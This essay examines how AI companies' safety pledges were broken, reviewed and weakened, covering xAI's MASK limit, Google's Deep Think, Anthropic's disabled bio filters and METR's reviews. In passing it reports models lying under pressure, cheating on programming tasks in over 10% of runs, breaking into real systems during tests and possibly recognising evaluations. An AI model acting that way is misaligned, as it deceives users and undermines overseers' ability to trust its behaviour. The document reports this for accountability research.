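xAI's case is the clearest, because both numbers in it came from the company. In the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025, the company set a condition for releasing a model. The model had to have a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported that its rate was 71.9%.

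xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post by AI Lab Watch. In the model's documentation, xAI argued that Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable of dangerous tasks than its main model, and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These might be reasons to write an exception for coding models, but the limit that AI Lab Watch quotes doesn't contain one. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, because it acts as well as answers.

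Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the MASK test. The company may have trained the model to meet the policy's limit, or the result may be a coincidence, since this was a different kind of model. Either way, the limit allows a model to lie almost half the time on the test. Stein-Perlman also thought MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so xAI could have obeyed its rule without becoming much safer.

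On 31 December 2025, xAI replaced the framework with one that it said complied with California's SB 53, which took effect the next day. The law explains the timing much better than the watchdog's claim does. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. AI Lab Watch had pointed out much the same weakness almost a year earlier.

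### Google's Deep Think

Google promised in its safety framework to re-evaluate a model if an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, in which case Google's first answer was wrong.

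The promise she quotes is only to evaluate, so Google may have kept it without publishing anything outsiders could check. Google had probably planned the Gemini 3.1 Pro documentation before anyone asked about Deep Think, so it is weak evidence that the question had any effect. Campaigners had raised a similar concern months before. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported worries that the way Google DeepMind released new models did not meet its public commitments on testing and transparency.

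### The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards

Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

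The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges that the filters should have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly. Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

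It is less clear whether Anthropic broke a promise, because it had labelled the relevant plan non-binding. The plan dates from October 2024 and still appears on the web page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the plan, Anthropic would carefully vet any partner for which it relaxed safeguards, to compensate. The contractor platforms fell well short of this.

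Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have caught the problem while it lasted. METR reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The mistake was in the sections on chemical and biological weapons, which METR said it had not reviewed. In those sections, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

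Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during tests, but a company that reports its own lapse also chooses how much to tell. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

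### What changed after METR's reviews

METR sorts its objections by severity. A critical issue would probably change a report's main conclusion, and METR found none in either of its 2026 reviews. A significant issue does not change that conclusion but makes a claim meaningfully less certain.

Anthropic sent METR its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One of these was that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training might also produce them. METR says Anthropic made the revisions in response to its comments.

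These revisions mostly improved Anthropic's argument. The remaining objections were harder to fix because they called for new experiments. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise that it was being tested, in which case good behaviour in the tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also listed evidence of misbehaviour from other sources, including a set of long programming tasks on which the model cheated in more than 10% of runs.

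#### The survey of 16 employees

METR's second review concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

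The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even though a 40% chance is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also thought the wording might push people towards low answers, since the key table described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see".

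Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting one of the five as a no, although that employee had never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which no one had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A reader who saw only this conclusion would think METR had endorsed the report, although METR had found the report's evidence inadequate.

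#### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered several subjects METR had raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic scored models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. This is the kind of additional evidence METR had asked for. Anthropic also responded to METR's main objection from March by arguing that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its results. Mowshowitz was not convinced.

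METR had also complained that Anthropic ignored the danger of AI greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's complaint probably did not prompt this estimate, because Anthropic's policy of 24 February already included a threshold about doubling the pace of progress, and METR began its second review on 6 March.

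Anthropic changed its risk ratings for other reasons. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, which it attributed to incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says the rating for automated research stayed at low but "with noticeably less conviction".

Monitoring is a similar case. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, instead of 10%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, said the company had extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. That is close to what METR recommended, but Anthropic announced it among the changes it made after its agents had broken into real systems. Anthropic may have taken the idea from METR and treated it as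 urgent because of those incidents.

The reviews may have had a clearer effect on the terms of later reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, and METR wrote in each that it wanted to move away from this arrangement. Anthropic never used the veto, and in October it gave METR terms that included no veto. By then Amodei had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence, so METR's request was at most one of the causes.

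No outsider had reviewed the August report when it came out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had been able to request an external review since April but had not done so. Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft with internal records, and the output described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and said it would have been worth addressing with more time, but published the report without doing so.

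### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

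| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in grades between the editions may mean little. The panel was largely the same but had a new member. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell why OpenAI fell from C+ to C.

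The institute chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. OpenAI might still object to Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, because Encode's general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. As one of seven experts, she could not have determined the result alone.

#### Whether companies responded to their grades

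Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved after a poor grade. It published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A company facing a legal deadline would probably have done this work whatever its grade.

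In the July edition, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. OpenAI extended its monitoring of internal tests in August, but the Hugging Face break-in is a far more likely reason than the institute's advice. After receiving a D, xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the Index began, and its grade fell to an F.

#### Whether the scores reward disclosure

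One of the six areas is information sharing, so the Index openly rewards disclosure to some extent. The three highest-ranked companies each received their best grade in that area. But when only the other five letter grades are averaged, the only change in the order is that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai.

The larger problem is that the experts need published evidence for the other areas too. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it cannot verify what companies claim. In the current harms area, where the experts could use test results that do not depend on a company's own account, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− and Meta a D−, yet Meta finished above both overall. The new indicator on military use may explain some of that difference, but the difference suggests that the two Chinese companies might rank higher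 if they published more.

Anthropic's missing filters are one example of what the experts could not see. The gap was open when the Winter 2025 edition came out. When evidence collection ended for the next edition, Anthropic had closed the gap but not yet disclosed it. The experts did not know about it when they gave Anthropic the highest score in July. In the edition after that, they could mark Anthropic down for the lapse, while a rival that had found a similar gap and not disclosed it would keep its grade.

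The Index is therefore better at comparing what companies have published than at measuring how safe they are. Its panel can also criticise a company for promising too little, which a finding of breach cannot do. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to breach, and the panel gave both an F.

### How companies weakened their promises

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's experts called the changes a "moving goalpost". Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported a similar conclusion from a third-party review that month.

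#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the strongest. Earlier versions of its policy required the company to pause if a model reached a certain capability and Anthropic could not provide the matching safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

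Gallagher reports two reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

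Kaplan argues that if Anthropic paused for six months and its rivals did not, it could lose customers without making the world much safer. But any promise to pause is likely to be expensive when it applies, and Anthropic knew this when it made the promise. Its rivals' speed is a reason to regret the pledge, but it also shows why a pledge that a company can withdraw gives outsiders little protection.

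Karnofsky's argument is stronger, and METR's reviews give it some support. A company that must take burdensome measures if a model crosses a threshold has a reason to design tests that will show the model below it. Anthropic's survey had leading wording and no answer lower than "below 50%". The company followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, though METR had no reason to think these follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. Still, Anthropic wrote on 10 February that ruling out the research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it dropped the pledge two weeks later.

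Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it removed the consequence of crossing it. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. These have been useful because they gave METR more to criticise, and because Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in the August report. But a critical report cannot stop a release the way the old pledge could have.

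#### Thresholds that moved

A company can also keep a promise but change when it applies. In May 2025, the month it first released models with its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard. The earlier version required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version made exceptions for all sophisticated insiders and for any insider whom a state had compromised.

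A year later, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, The Next Web reports. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help people trying to build these weapons but did not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that the models were below the old one.

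Anthropic said the revision better reflected the danger it was worried about. That may be right, since the need for rare expertise could well be the main obstacle to building such a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but argues that changing one should be much harder than it is now, especially when a particular model is about to cross the limit it sets. Otherwise a company will nearly always find a reason to exempt the current case.

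### Why precise promises attract more findings

Suppose two developers each finish a round of safety tests three months and three days after the previous round. The one that promised to test every three months has broken its promise, but the one that promised to test "regularly" has not.

xAI's frameworks show how much the wording matters. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave the limit for one test as "X%", with 15% as an example, and said it would choose its thresholds later. Nobody could have shown that it had exceeded X%. Six months later it committed itself to a number, and within a few weeks a watchdog had caught it on the wrong side. Google's phrase "material increase in performance" falls in between. Most people would probably say that a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is material, but Google could still argue about whether its earlier tests covered the new version.

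Counting findings can therefore make a careful company look worse than an evasive one. It also gives developers another reason, besides SB 53, to keep numbers and dates out of their promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the framework sets out risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which she says is not legally binding.

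Gallagher points to financial accounting as an alternative to letting AI developers write their own standards. A separate body writes the accounting rules that American companies' auditors apply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites, thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His objection is weaker against a specialist body that could revise its rules every few months, but no such body exists for AI.

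### Whether findings caused the weakening

There is no good evidence that an outside finding caused any of these companies to weaken a promise. Kaplan gave competition as the reason for dropping the pledge to pause, and Karnofsky described pressure that came from the pledge itself. No outside body had found Anthropic in breach of that pledge. The timing of Anthropic's and xAI's compliance documents suggests that SB 53 prompted them.

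The one documented link between a lapse and a looser promise comes from Anthropic's review of its own conduct. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It "resolved" the problem partly by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. It had also designed some tests without the safety margin its policy required, and it changed the policy to reflect this too. The lapses were minor and the explanations are plausible, but in both cases the company changed the rule to match what it had done.

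Outside findings could have the same effect without leaving public evidence. A manager who saw a watchdog use xAI's 50% limit against the company might keep numbers out of the next framework. Nobody would record this as a weakened promise, because the company would never have published the precise version. Earlier drafts or former employees might reveal the change, and an embedded evaluator who could read the drafts would be well placed to notice it.
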